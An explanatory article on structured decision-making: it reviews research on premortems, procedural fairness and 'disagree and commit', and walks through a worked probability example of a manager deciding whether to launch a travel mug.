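Klein says that imagining a failure improves people's ability to identify its causes correctly by 30%. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment behind this figure counted the reasons people gave but did not check whether they were good. Collins finds better support in Gallop and Bischoff's study of 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams spent 45 minutes looking for risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Experts who did not know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the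 brainstorming teams did.

Premortems also lower confidence. Collins describes an experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. A much smaller experiment in *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found no difference in confidence between students who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group.

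Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too sure before. If the manager is 97% confident in undisputed decisions and is right about 97% of them, a premortem that lowers her confidence to 85% makes her worse calibrated. She should use the premortem to find things to check, not to recalculate her odds.

Premortems can also produce excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) studied 2,345 people who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident than those who imagined succeeding, but they tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The manager can respond by asking what the company could have done about each cause on the list.

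Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who guessed that a premortem would usually improve a plan but not lead people to abandon it. To stop a bad launch, the manager needs a rule for changing her mind.

### Step five: set what would change the decision

Before anyone reads the answers from the first three steps, the manager writes down what would stop the launch. If she waits, she can always decide that the objections were not good enough.

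In the earlier example, a launch is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 62.5%, and the manager's colleagues are independent and each right 80% of the time. Colleagues who agree with her offset some of the objections, so the number of objections needed to change her decision depends on how many people answer.

| Colleagues who answer | Objections that should stop the launch | Her chance of being right with that many | Her chance with one fewer |
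|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 36% | 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 12% | 69% |
| 4 | 3 | 36% | 90% |
| 5 | 4 | 12% | 69% |

If failures cost more, fewer objections should be enough to stop a launch. With a break-even point of 83%, two objections out of three should be enough. Whatever the vote, a single fact can also be enough, such as a test showing that the lid leaks.

The case for this step rests on calculation, and none of the research described here tested whether leaders who set such rules follow them. The manager could get around her rule by deciding afterwards that two objections were the same. A colleague who wants to block a launch could also recruit a second objector, though collecting the answers before people talk makes that harder.

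### Step six: decide, explain and record the objection

The manager then decides and tells her colleagues what she chose, which objections she considered and why they did not change her mind. She records in her log each objection and who made it.

People seem to accept a decision they opposed more readily when they think the procedure was fair. In *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams*, Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995) found that team members saw the procedure as fairer when leaders considered their views, and that members who saw it as fairer were more committed to the decision and trusted the leader more. The study measured commitment by whether members accepted the decision and intended to help carry it out, not by their later work.

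Kim and Mauborgne (2003), in *Fair Process*, recommend involving people in decisions that affect them, explaining the final choice, and making clear what it requires of them. They stress that a fair process does not require consensus. Their example is a lift manufacturer that introduced a new way of working at two plants. At the first, where relations with staff had been good, managers brought in consultants without explaining why, and trust collapsed. At the second, managers expected trouble, but they explained the change and involved employees, who accepted it. The plants may have differed in other ways, so the example illustrates the argument without proving it.

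People who find a procedure unfair can do damage without openly refusing to cooperate. *Procedural justice, strategic decision making, and the knowledge economy* argues that they keep ideas to themselves and drag their feet. But a fair hearing does not make a decision correct, and people may work just as hard to carry out a wrong one. If a leader asks for views only to win support, staff will probably realize this when their objections never change anything.

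Some companies ask people to *disagree and commit*, which means stating their objection and then fully supporting the decision. Jeff Bezos recommended this in his 2016 shareholder letter because it saves time. He gave the example of telling a team that he doubted a television project, then backing it because the team believed in it.

This lets a team act without unanimity, so no one person can hold up a launch. Someone who objected can also put full effort into the work without pretending to agree.

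The practice fails when a leader asks for commitment before hearing the disagreement. If the manager opens the meeting with "I need everyone behind this", the colleague who doubts the lid may say nothing, and she will take his silence for agreement. Commitment also shouldn't stop people from reporting bad news after the launch, or require them to go along with something dangerous or illegal. These studies of fair procedure did not test the phrase or the practice.

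### Thirty minutes for a travel mug

The manager meets three colleagues to decide on the mug. Everyone has read a two-page summary.

| Minutes | What happens | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | The manager states the question without giving her view | Experiments on groups that begin divided |
| 2–6 | Everyone, including her, writes a probability and a main reason, and puts the sheet face down | Experiments on writing before talking, and calculation |
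| 6–16 | They do a premortem, with five minutes to write and five to read out | Experiments on finding risks and lowering confidence |
| 16–18 | She writes on the board what would stop the launch | Calculation only |
| 18–24 | They turn over the sheets and discuss the objections | Experiments on real dissent |
| 24–30 | She decides, explains and records the objections | Research on attitudes, and practice |

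In the premortem, the sales manager writes that the mug failed because it did not fit the cup holders in cars. Someone measures the sample and finds that it fits. The manager then writes that she will stop the launch if all three colleagues object, or if the lid leaks in a test.

The sheets show that she is 90% sure the mug will cover its costs. Her usual colleague is 80% sure it will fail because of the lid. The operations manager is also 80% sure it will fail, but because the supplier is unreliable. The sales manager is 80% sure it will succeed. The two objections are about different problems, so she counts both, and her confidence falls to 69%, which is still above 62.5%.

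She says the launch will go ahead in March, that she now puts its chances at about 70%, and that it depends on a lid test on Thursday. She asks the colleague who doubted the lid to choose the test, and the operations manager to find a second supplier. Both objections go into the log under the names of the people who made them.

The meeting takes two hours of working time in total. If the three colleagues are each right 80% of the time, independently of her and of each other, such meetings would prevent about 4.4 of her mistakes in every 100 decisions, so preventing one mistake would take about 45 working hours. If she spoke first and each colleague then repeated her view half the time, it would take about 360 hours.
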